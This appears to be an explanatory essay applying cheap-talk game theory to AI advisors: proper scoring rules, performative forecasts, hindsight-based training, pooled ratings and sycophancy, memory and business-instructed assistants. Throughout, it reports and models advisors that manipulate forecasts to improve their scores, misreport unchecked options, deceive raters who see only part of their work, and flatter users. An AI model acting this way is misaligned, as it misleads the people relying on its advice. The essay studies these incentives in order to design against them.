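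Users lose this benefit if they adapt much more slowly. Suppose that after each release, they move only a tenth of the way towards the correct response to each message. When the model stops using its lowest message, the users' response to that message starts close to 0 and rises slowly towards 1/2. Once the response passes about 0.05, the model starts using the message again in the very lowest states, and the response falls back. The response never gets high enough for the model to use the message in middle states, so play stays close to the two-message equilibrium, and the users' loss is about 0.031.

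Calvano and colleagues conjecture that slow receivers could do even worse. A sender that trains on outdated responses may overcorrect, because the receiver's behaviour has already changed. Its reports could become more and more extreme, and the cycles could widen or collapse until the messages convey nothing. Nobody has tested this. In the example, slow users lose the advantage of the cycle but still do much better than they would without advice. However, the example has only one bias, and the developer always finds the exact best response.

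How fast people adapt depends partly on feedback. A host who follows a suggested price learns within weeks whether guests book, but users who never find out whether advice was good will probably keep interpreting the model's messages the same way through several releases. The model then adapts to users who hardly adapt, the case Calvano and colleagues worry about.

People also can't easily give new meanings to ordinary words. If a model stopped calling any investment "low risk", its users wouldn't conclude that the phrase now meant average risk. Users who keep the old meaning would stop the cycle in the example and bring play to the two-message equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which the sender's payoff falls slightly when it departs from the literal meaning or some receivers take every message literally. The same patterns appeared, and the sender learned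 to use the messages in their natural sense. A small share of users who take messages literally therefore doesn't seem to prevent the cycling.

In all of these studies, the researchers write b into the sender's reward before the first round and never change it, so only behaviour adapts. The studies therefore test whether players reach an equilibrium, but not the model's other assumptions about the bias. The results apply most directly to an advisor whose developer rewards it for what users do, such as one that a platform trains on completed bookings. An advisor trained on approval has no reason to start the cycle, because its reward doesn't depend on the user's action. However, each new round of ratings may change its objective. If b rose from one release to the next, users would have to learn a new bias as well as a new code.

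## Rewarding the advisor for accurate predictions or good decisions

A developer who retrains an advisor in rounds also chooses what each round rewards. Rewarding approval produces a bias that nobody chose, but another reward might set b to zero. The developer could reward accurate predictions, or the results of the decisions that users make on the advisor's advice. Either reward removes the bias in a simple case, but complications in giving advice can bring it back.

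### Why accuracy rewards honesty

Suppose that a user wants to know how likely an event is, such as a treatment working. The advisor believes that the probability is p and reports q. Later everybody sees whether the event happened (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and the advisor receives −(x − q)². Its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if q = p. The advisor therefore does best by reporting what it believes. A payment with this property is called a proper scoring rule. This one is the Brier score, from 1950. Another is the logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what happened.

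Developers already use the logarithmic rule to train language models. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss they minimise when training a model to predict text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The conditions for honesty hold in pretraining because the next token is already fixed and the model's prediction can't change it. But the rule rewards only accuracy about the text, not about the world the text describes.

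The proof needs three conditions. Somebody must observe the outcome whatever the advisor reports, the report must not change p, and the advisor must care only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls the last condition "patently false" in many real uses, because experts often care how people use their forecasts. Suppose the user's action equals the report q, and the advisor gains an extra 0.1 per unit of the action. It maximises −(q − p)² + 0.1q and reports p + 0.05. Doubling the weight on accuracy halves the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The score acts like the lying cost in Kartik's model, which makes a biased sender more informative without changing its preferences over actions.

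### Predictions that change the outcome

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AI's recession forecast, which could worry investors and so harm the economy. Researchers call predictions that influence outcomes performative, and the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that they occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

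Let the probability of an event after a report q be 0.2 + 0.6q. The only report that comes true is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the advisor reports 0, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected squared error is 0.20. Reporting 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and gives the same error. In general the expected squared error is

0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.5, so the honest report has the worst expected score. Reporting 0 misstates the probability by 0.2, but it makes the event easier to predict, which raises the advisor's score by more than the misstatement lowers it.

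Weaker influence produces a smaller distortion. If each unit of the report q raises the probability p by s, where s is below 1/2, the best report satisfies q − p = s(q − 1/2), unless it lies at an end of the scale. Suppose p = 0.24 + 0.2q, so the honest report is 0.30. The advisor instead reports 0.23, and the true probability becomes 0.29. The bias pushes reports away from 1/2 and disappears only if the honest report is exactly 1/2. In this example, the distortion lowers the advisor's expected error only from 0.210 to 0.207, so training might never find it.

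Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general, and that under mild assumptions the report with the best expected score almost never matches the probabilities that result from it. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the two was 0.10. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react so that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. The expected squared errors of these honest forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so an advisor choosing among them to minimize squared error would avoid 0.6 but be indifferent between the bank probably surviving and probably failing.

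The researchers show that, with only two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the advisor's best report as close as desired to an honest one, but it must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than at others. No rule can bring the best report that close to honest with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a class of rules for two outcomes that discourages manipulation.

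A change in training works more generally. Developers can train each new version on the outcomes that followed the previous version's reports. No version gets credit for changing outcomes, so each learns only to match them. In the first example, if the initial version reports 0, the event happens 20 percent of the time. The next version learns to report 0.20, and later ones report 0.32, 0.39 and so on towards 0.5. Reinforcement learning that scores each report on the outcome it produced would instead push a report of 0.45 down to 0.

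Training on past outcomes leads to honest forecasts but not necessarily to good outcomes. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 eventually leads to 0.1, and a first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.9.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a remedy in which advisors compete for a fixed total, so that one gains only what another loses. Suppose two advisors both correctly report a probability of 0.5, readers respond to the average report, and each advisor earns its rival's squared error minus its own. If one advisor raises its report by 0.1 and the readers' response raises the probability by 0.03, that advisor is wrong by 0.07 and its rival by only 0.03, so it loses. Making the event more predictable helps both advisors equally, so neither earns anything from it.

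### Outcomes that nobody records

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes another way to deal with influence, asking for a separate forecast for each action the user could take. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the user's action, it can't change the probability of the outcome given each action. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may prove false because officials respond with social distancing, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it remains correct whatever they do.

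However, the user takes only one action, so nobody can check the other forecasts. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The user takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest advisor has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the advisor instead reports 0.2 for A and the correct 0.25 for B, the user takes B, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The user's chance of success halves, and nobody can find out that the report about A was false because the user didn't take A.

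The same problem arises when the user chooses between acting and doing nothing. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p, and the user gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The expected gain is 4p − 1, so the user wants to act if p is above 1/4. If the advisor pays a squared-error penalty only when the user acts, it should always report a probability below 1/4, because it receives no penalty for projects the user doesn't try.

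The developer could add a bonus each time the user acts. With a bonus of 0.25, the advisor no longer discourages good projects, but it promotes bad ones. If a project's true probability of success is 0.1, the advisor can report just over 0.25, expect a penalty of 0.11 and gain 0.14 overall. The user's expected loss is then 0.6. No other bonus works either, because it would have to be at least 0.25 to stop the advisor from discouraging a project with a 50% chance of success, and at most 0.0625 to stop it from promoting one that is certain to fail.

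Choosing actions partly at random can solve the problem. In a method by Chen and colleagues, the user sometimes takes an action that the forecasts don't favour, and the developer divides the advisor's score by the probability of the action taken. If the user takes an action 5 percent of the time, the advisor's score for it is multiplied by twenty, so the advisor has a reason to be honest about every action. But some users have to take what looks like the worse action, which is hard to justify for medical treatment or savings.

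Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only (q − p)², the part of the error that the advisor could have avoided, and estimating p from several cases with the same forecast and action. This makes the honest report optimal again when a report influences the outcome. It also removes the reward for steering the user from A to B, but the advisor still has no positive reason to be honest about A.

### Paying for a reputation for accuracy

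Often nobody applies a scoring rule, and an expert just wants to be seen as accurate. *Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2014) describes earlier work by Ottaviani and Sørensen, which found that under very general conditions, experts with only this motive cannot be honest. When one state seems much more likely than the other, such experts ignore evidence against the more likely state.

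For example, suppose that an analyst is equally likely to be good, with information that is right 90 percent of the time, or bad, with information that is right 60 percent of the time. Neither the analyst nor the client knows which. If the client expects the analyst to be honest, a correct report raises the probability that the analyst is good from 0.5 to 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.2. Only 20 percent of companies of a certain kind succeed. When the analyst's information is favourable, the chance of success rises to 43 percent. Failure is still more likely, so the analyst protects its reputation by predicting failure. A client who wants to invest whenever the chance of success is above 25 percent would have invested if the analyst had reported the favourable information.

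The same analyst would report 0.43 under a Brier score. The loss comes from judging experts on whether they were right, not on the probabilities they gave. Developers create a similar incentive if they mark a model's answers only as right or wrong, because the model then does best by giving the most likely answer, even when it is very unsure.

Pavesi and Scotti add a known conflict of interest. Their expert puts weight k on persuading the client that the state is high and the remaining weight on its reputation. In the example, with both states equally likely beforehand, the analyst is honest if k is at most 0.29. If the client is 90 percent sure that the analyst is good, the limit falls to 0.19, because the client gives more weight to the analyst's word, which makes misleading the client more rewarding, and because a single mistake does less damage to the analyst's reputation. They conclude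 that a client may do better to consult a less reputable expert when the conflict of interest is serious.

Reputation distorts an expert's advice more if the advice also determines whether people learn the outcome. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of a critic who likes a film by a little-known director but pans it, since readers who stay away will never find out that it was good. Suppose the critic has the same abilities as the analyst and 40 percent of such films are good, so a film that makes a favourable impression has a 67 percent chance of being good. If readers always learned the truth, the critic's expected reputation would be 0.47 after an honest review and 0.33 after a false one. If a bad review keeps everyone away, the critic's reputation after the false review is 0.53, because readers think that someone who agrees with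 the general expectation is more likely to be a good critic.

Camara and Dupuis also find that a better reputation can make an expert less credible, because a famous critic's bad review keeps more people away from a film. Competing experts and readers' reviews can reduce the distortion by providing other evidence about the film.

### Sharing the user's payoff

Rewarding accuracy can also favour predictable actions over good ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to turn out badly. With four outcomes, an honest expert who recommends the best action gets an accuracy score of 1/4, while one who recommends the bad action gets 1.

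The developer could instead give the advisor a share of the user's payoff. If the share is a tenth, the advisor's payoff in the 1982 game is −0.1(a − θ)². The advisor's ideal action is then θ, so the bias b is zero and full revelation is an equilibrium. The uninformative equilibrium remains, though simple learning algorithms moved away from it when interests agreed.

The advisor's rewards for success and failure must be in the same proportion as the user's gains and losses, or its advice will be biased. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p, and the user gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The user wants to act when p is above 1/4. If the developer rewards the advisor with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the advisor expects 2p − 1 from action and recommends it only when p is above 1/2. If every p is equally likely, the two disagree about a quarter of all projects.

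The table compares the rewards for this user, again with every p equally likely. A user without advice always acts and gains 1 on average, while a fully informed user gains 1.125.

| Advisor's reward | When the advisor wants action | Gain if the user believes it | Gain if the user knows its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error penalty, only if the user acts | Never | 0 | 1 |
| The same penalty plus a bonus of 0.25 | Always | 1 | 1 |
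| 1 for success, −1 for failure | p above 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A share of the user's payoff | p above 1/4 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

In this example, the advisor with payments of 1 and −1 is useless to the user because the gains from avoiding many bad projects exactly equal the losses from missing good ones.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a reward can guarantee honest recommendations only if, for each report, it is a non-negative multiple of the user's payoff plus a constant. They compare this to owning shares in the user's project. The advisor can also reveal how good it thinks the project is by choosing how many shares to buy at a rising price. Suppose it expects a payoff of μ per share, reports μ̂, and receives μ̂y − μ̂²/2, where y is the user's actual payoff. It then does best by reporting μ̂ = μ. In the example, a project with even odds has an expected payoff of 1, so an advisor that reports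 1 expects to receive 0.5, while one that reports 2 expects to receive nothing.

However, they prove that no such reward can give the advisor a strict incentive to reveal anything else about the outcome, such as how risky it is. Boeken and colleagues get around this by assuming that the best action beats every other by a known minimum, then adding an accuracy bonus too small to make the advisor prefer a worse action. In their example, action A's chance of success is 0.25 higher than action B's, so the bonus could be up to 0.2. An advisor that steers the user to B then loses more from the user's lower chance of success than it gains from the accuracy bonus. When two options are nearly equal, the bonus has to be tiny, so the advisor has little incentive to be accurate about the hardest decisions.

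### Training on simulated hindsight

Developers who reward outcomes have to wait for them, and some decisions are too dangerous to experiment with. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate what happens after the user's decision, and collects ratings only then. Ratings given right after a conversation depend on the user's expectations, which the advisor has just influenced. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the advisor's claims, so a false claim can't improve it.

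The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot saw a table of three products' features, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's payoff was up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price, 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average payoff was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the average payoff was 0.18.

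A study with 200 people found a similar pattern for chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. At first, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally on a scale from 1 to 5, but their opinions changed once they learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
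| User's payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The simulator may be wrong. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model. The customers' payoff fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. Random errors in the simulator do limited harm because the chatbot can't exploit them by misleading the customer. Systematic errors are more serious because the chatbot learns from them. If the simulator always underestimates how often cheap laptops break, the chatbot will learn to recommend them too often.

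The studies also used small models and simple choices, in which a product either met a stated requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. People in their study who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so this kind of feedback wouldn't penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

A further objection is that rewarding outcomes may give a model an objective that depends on what users do, and so lead it to offset their corrections. Even a small remaining bias would then matter. A strategic sender with b = 0.02 leaves the user with a loss of 0.0065 in the best equilibrium, about ten times the loss from a frozen policy that overstates by 0.2 if the user corrects for it. But the frozen policy is worse for the many users who don't correct for a bias. Rewarding outcomes therefore still looks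 better for ordinary users, provided that the rewards are close to right.

### Outcomes that raters see only in part

Rewards that leave out part of the outcome can create exactly the bias that the 1982 model assumes. Suppose that a patient has to choose how strong a dose of a drug to take. The patient's full payoff is −(a − θ)². This includes side effects that cost 0.2a and appear only after the patient has rated the advice. The rating therefore reflects

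−(a − θ)² + 0.2a = −(a − θ − 0.1)² + 0.2θ + 0.01

The advisor can't change the last two terms, so it behaves as if it had a fixed bias of 0.1. If the user knows this and the advisor is strategic, the user's loss in the best equilibrium is 0.031. The bias is constant only because the hidden cost rises in proportion to the dose. If it rose faster, the bias would be different in each state.

The further ahead raters look, the less of the outcome they miss. Liang and colleagues bound the error from stopping a simulation after N steps. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the total reward is at most 10, and the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This assumes that the simulation is correct and that the rater notices everything in it.

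Raters may also fail to see what the advisor did. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang et al., 2024), a theoretical paper cited by Liang and colleagues, suggests that training on feedback from people who can't fully observe an assistant's actions could teach it to deceive them. For example, if users see a report's conclusion but not the search behind it, an advisor that skips the search and sounds certain could earn the same reward as one that did the search.

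### Predictors without goals

If any reward for influencing users can go wrong, developers might build an advisor that only predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this as oracle AI, a system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Such an advisor would have no preference over the user's actions, so b would be undefined rather than zero.

The recession and bank-run examples show that training a predictor with a proper scoring rule can give it a reason to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore want predictors that don't consider their own influence or, failing that, training methods that don't reward them for it. One such method is to train only on questions about events that are already over, because the predictor can't influence the answers during training.

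The advisor could instead predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. In the first example, suppose the event would have a probability of 0.3 without any report. If the advisor publishes 0.3, the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. A user who knows how readers respond can correct for this, but most users don't know.

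Users of a predictor also have to turn its forecasts into decisions. If someone adds software that chooses actions based on the forecasts, the whole system has preferences over outcomes even if the predictor has none. A bias could enter through that software or through the choice of which forecasts to show.

Developers could also keep the ordinary reward for advice and separately reward the advisor for the accuracy of a second message that states its honest estimate. If only testers see the second message and it has no effect on the first reward, an advisor that cares about its scores has no reason to distort it. If users read it too, an advisor with a preference over their actions has the same incentive to mislead them, and losing the separate reward becomes another lying cost. Testers also need an independent way to check the truth, at least for a sample of answers, or they will reward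 second messages that merely sound candid.

### Whether the model learns the reward it gets

All these results assume that the advisor maximises its reward, but training may instill some other goal or none. Suppose developers train a model with a Brier score on thousands of questions about past events. The model could learn to report what it believes or to minimise its error by any means. Both would earn the same reward, because no report can change the past. Suppose the model then forecasts an event whose probability is 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is its report. A model that states its belief and allows for its influence would report 0.5, while one that minimises its error would report 0 or 1. Testers could look for this difference by having a model forecast in a simulated market that responds to its reports.

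Liang and colleagues found some sign that training on outcomes has effects beyond the rewarded task. After training on shopping alone, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on tests for made-up information (higher is better), compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings. Its answers also shifted slightly less with users' stated preferences. The model may have learned to be more accurate in general, but these tests don't show whether its objective also includes users making good decisions.

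The two kinds of advisor report differently if a user wrongly believes that the advisor exaggerates and announces a correction. An advisor with a habit of accuracy doesn't change its report, while one whose goal is a good decision by the user raises its report to offset the correction. The second advisor's bias is zero in the sense used in cheap talk theory, but a tester who compared its report with the facts would conclude that it exaggerates.

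## One advisor serving many users

A developer that rewards an advisor for good decisions must also choose whose decisions count. Millions of people use a released language model, often through another business's product, and its training combines feedback from many of them. The model may be biased in one direction with one user and in the opposite direction with another, so no single value of b describes it. Economists have studied cheap talk with several listeners since the 1980s, and in their models the outcome depends largely on whether the sender can tell each listener something different.

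### Two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked why people make some claims in public and others in private. In their model the state has two possible values, and each of two listeners wants to take the action that fits the state. The sender's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners' actions.

One of their examples is a firm that talks to a bond-rating agency and to a union. The firm wants a high rating and low wage demands, whatever its true condition. The illustrative numbers below show what the firm gains or loses when a listener acts on the truth rather than on the opposite belief.

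| Year | Agency knows the truth | Union knows the truth | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Weak | −2 | +3 | +1 |

If the firm spoke only to the agency, it would claim a strong year every time, so the agency would ignore it. If it spoke only to the union, it would always claim a weak year, and the union would ignore it too. A public statement reaches both, and telling the truth is then worth 1 to the firm in either year, so both can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

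In general, a sender can be honest with one listener in private if it gains from telling the truth in both states. It can be honest with two listeners in public if the sum of its payoffs from honesty with each is not negative in either state. If the firm had a lot to gain from the agency's trust and only a little from misleading the union, the agency's presence would make public statements credible to the union too. This is called one-sided discipline. If the temptation to mislead the union were stronger, the agency would learn nothing from public statements either. This is called subversion, and it may be why letters of recommendation are private, because a writer who knows that the subject will read the letter may be less honest. Two listeners with whom the sender would be honest in private can't subvert each other, because the sum of two positive payoffs is positive.

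A second listener can also make the sender prefer silence. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both think they have an even chance, both may stay with the firm, but one would leave if the boss told them the truth. With a single listener, the sender in their model always does at least as well in an honest equilibrium as in an uninformative one.

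### The average bias

Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, carried the idea over to the 1982 model. Suppose that users A and B have the same ideal action, θ, but the sender wants θ + b_A from one and θ + b_B from the other:

Sender: −(a_A − θ − b_A)² − (a_B − θ − b_B)²

If the sender talks to each user in private, it plays two separate games. If it sends one public message, both users draw the same conclusion and take the same action a. Writing b̄ for the average of the two biases, the sender's payoff becomes

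−2(a − θ − b̄)² − (b_A − b_B)²/2

The message can't affect the last term, so the sender behaves as if it faced one user and had the bias b̄. Goltsman and Pavlov show that if the sender cares more about one listener, the average gives that listener more weight. (In their version the listeners' ideal actions differ and the sender's doesn't, which leads to the same equilibria.)

| Bias towards A, B | Average | Losses of A, B in private | Loss of each in public | Case |
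|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.083, 0.083 | 0 | Mutual discipline |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0, 0.083 | 0.036 | One-sided discipline |
| 0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0, 0.083 | 0.061 | One-sided discipline |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0, 0.083 | 0.083 | Subversion |

If the sender's bias is 0.3 toward user A and −0.3 toward user B, it can't credibly tell either of them anything in private. In public it can reveal everything to both, because an exaggeration loses more with B than it gains with A. Public messages can still be informative when the biases don't cancel exactly. With biases of 0.3 and −0.2, the average is 0.05, so the sender can use three distinct public messages, and each user loses only 0.016.

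With biases of 0 and 0.6, the sender would tell A everything in private but convey nothing to either user in public. In the cases between these extremes, public messages help B and hurt A. If b_A is 0, public messages produce a smaller total loss than private ones when b_B is between 0.25 and about 0.29, and a larger one above that. The sender prefers whichever format gives the users the smaller total loss, since its own loss equals that total plus a constant.

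The sender can do better still by combining public and private messages. In a mirror image of one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, A's bias is 0 and B's is 0.25. The sender announces publicly whether the state is above or below 0.268, then tells A the exact state in private only if it is below 0.268. A loses 0.033 and B loses 0.034, a total of 0.067, compared with 0.073 for public messages alone and 0.083 for private ones.

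The announcement helps because it stops the sender from telling the users conflicting things. When the state is just under 0.268, the sender would like to give A the exact figure and let B think that the state is high, but both have heard that it is low. The sender also has to withhold information about high states from A, although it has no wish to mislead A. If it told A everything, the public announcement would matter only to B, and a sender with a bias of 0.25 can't credibly tell B anything.

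A message can count as public in this model even if only one person hears it. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that the same equations describe a sender who talks to one listener without knowing which of two kinds of listener it is. A language model in a private chat is in this position if it can't tell what kind of user it is talking to.

### What people do with a second audience

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. A sender saw the result of a coin toss and announced "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Each listener then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds with one listener and 20 with two, and their partners and payoffs changed over the rounds.

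The senders behaved much as the theory predicts. In the game of mutual discipline, they told the truth 43 percent of the time to one listener alone and 63 percent to the other alone, but 94 percent when they addressed both. Adding a listener whom they wanted to mislead cut their honesty from 97 to 80 percent, while the theory predicts a fall of 50 points. Battaglini and Makarov compared each two-listener game with the one-listener games that made it up. The theory correctly predicted the change, or lack of change, in the senders' behaviour in all ten comparisons and in the listeners' behaviour in eight.

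The listeners made large mistakes. In the game of one-sided discipline, the senders told the truth 92 percent of the time, but the listener whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on the message only 17 percent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. This can't fully explain the mistakes, because in the game of subversion the listener whose interests matched the sender's overreacted to the added listener, acting on only 22 percent of messages although 80 percent were true.

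The students made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, especially in the games they found hardest. The published version, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (2014), also reports that senders conveyed more information in games with an honest equilibrium than in games with only an uninformative one. Unlike the students, users of a language model can't see everybody's payoffs, and someone who considers only the model's possible incentive to mislead them could distrust advice that the presence of other users keeps honest.

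### Feedback from everybody

Suppose a developer trains a model on pooled ratings from all its users, and the model has no information about the person it is talking to. One group of raters rewards advice that leads to actions 0.3 too high, and another rewards advice that leads to actions 0.3 too low. If the model is strategic, the average-bias rule applies, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback. If the groups supply equal feedback, the model is honest. If the first group supplies 80 percent of the feedback, the bias is 0.18 and every user loses 0.053. Once that group's share passes about 92 percent, the model's messages carry no information.

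When a model earns approval by agreeing with users and gives them all the same report, that report leans towards their average expectation. Suppose the state is 0.30 and the approval weight w is 0.25. If half of the users expect 0.10 and half expect 0.50, the model's best single report is 0.30. If half expect 0.50 and half expect 0.70, it is 0.375, which misleads everyone who believes it. Using a single report therefore removes the error caused by users' disagreements, but not the error caused by mistakes they share.

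Some leanings, such as opposed political views, probably cancel in this way. The wish to hear that one's own poem is good does not, because most authors share it and the model can infer it from a request for comments on "my poem".

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far pooled ratings favour agreement. They had a language model grade how strongly the answers in three public datasets validated the user. In tests, the grader matched people's judgements about 92 percent of the time. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was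 that the two answers were equally validating.

The leaning was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as with a correct factual claim. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users compare models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators come from five countries. The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters can't account for the whole difference. Still, the bias of a pooled model seems to depend on whom the developer asks and how, and a large pool of raters doesn't guarantee neutrality.

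Many developers also use a language model as the judge, and then there are no users' leanings to average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge. The judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down.

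### How much one user matters

Users collectively shape a model trained on their ratings, but each user has almost no influence alone. Suppose that a million people rate equally often and that the model's approval weight is the average of theirs. If one user stops rewarding agreement, so that their own weight goes from 0.4 to 0, the model's weight falls by only 0.0000004, whereas it would fall to zero if every user did the same. Rating carefully takes effort, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people, so each user has a reason to leave it to the rest.

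Any one user has about as little influence over the model's bias as an insurance customer has over the agent's commission. Treating the bias as a constant b assumes, among other things, that the players' actions won't change it. This assumption holds for a single conversation but fails for the population of users.

The same arithmetic changes what happens when a user corrects for the bias. In the 1982 model, a correction fails because the sender offsets it. A model trained on everybody's reactions offsets only the average correction. Suppose the model has a bias of 0.2 and its reports may go beyond the ends of the scale. A share s of users know the bias and subtract d from each report, while the others believe every word. The model's best report is

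m = θ + 0.2 + sd

so the informed users recover θ exactly if d = 0.2/(1 − s). If 1 percent of users are informed, they subtract 0.202 and lose nothing, while the others lose 0.041. If half are informed, they have to subtract 0.4, and the others' loss rises to 0.16. An informed user benefits from other people's credulity and makes the advice those people get slightly worse. As s approaches 1, the necessary correction grows without limit, which is the familiar failure of full honesty with a single receiver who knows the bias.

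### When the model can tell users apart

Many chatbots now keep notes about the user or reread earlier conversations before answering. In the theory, this turns public messages into private ones. The users with biases of 0.3 and −0.3, who learned everything from a pooled model, now learn nothing. When A's bias is 0 and B's is 0.6, A gains and B is no worse off. Personalisation therefore helps users the model already agrees with and hurts those whom other users' biases had protected.

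The approval model gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the users who expected 0.10 and 0.50 both received a report of 0.30. A model that knows what each user expects will tell the first 0.25 and the second 0.35.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for such effects with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. Several models then answered requests for personal advice with and without context from these chats, and an AI judge assessed whether the answers were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, raised agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

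Their other test comes closer to a separate bias for each user. Students read political explanations written with and without their own history and rated how well each reflected their views. The history made a difference only when the model could infer those views, which GPT 4.1 Mini did at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. For these students, the explanations moved towards their views by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The theory of private messages predicts this, although the sample is small and a student might reasonably want an explanation in familiar terms.

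Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 prompts that invited the model to agree with a claim, each written for an invented user. Putting that user's profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, but earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable after synthetic conversations that involved no real user. Part of the measured effect is therefore a general change in how models respond after a personal conversation, which would not give each user a different bias.

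The design of the memory matters too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and reports that they deferred more to users' misconceptions than models that reread the chat. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation, plausibly because notes taken only from the user's side record the misconception without the correction. The paper proposes including the assistant's own replies in the extraction and summarising the history.

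Memory also restores the influence that a single user loses when ratings are pooled. A complaint that would have almost no effect among a million ratings can go into the model's notes and change its next answer without retraining. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly studied whether personalisation makes models more persuasive, and much less often whether it makes them easier to persuade. If it does both, a user who states a mistaken view could get it back in a more convincing form.

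### The business in between

Many people meet a language model through a shop, a bank or an employer, which gives the model instructions of its own. Suppose that such a business wants the customer's action to be 0.5 above the customer's best action, and that the model gives the business's wishes the weight β:

−(1 − β)(a − θ)² − β(a − θ − 0.5)²

Apart from a constant, this equals −(a − θ − 0.5β)², so the model has a fixed bias of 0.5β. With a weight of 0.2, the bias is 0.1 and the customer's loss in the best equilibrium is 0.031. With a weight of 0.5 or more, the bias is at least 0.25 and the customer learns nothing.

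If customers know the weight, they aren't fooled on average, so the business's expected loss is the customer's loss plus 0.25, and the business does best with β = 0. If customers believe every report, a weight of 0.4 cuts the business's loss from 0.25 to 0.09. A business therefore profits from a slanted assistant only if enough customers fail to notice the slant, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that many would.

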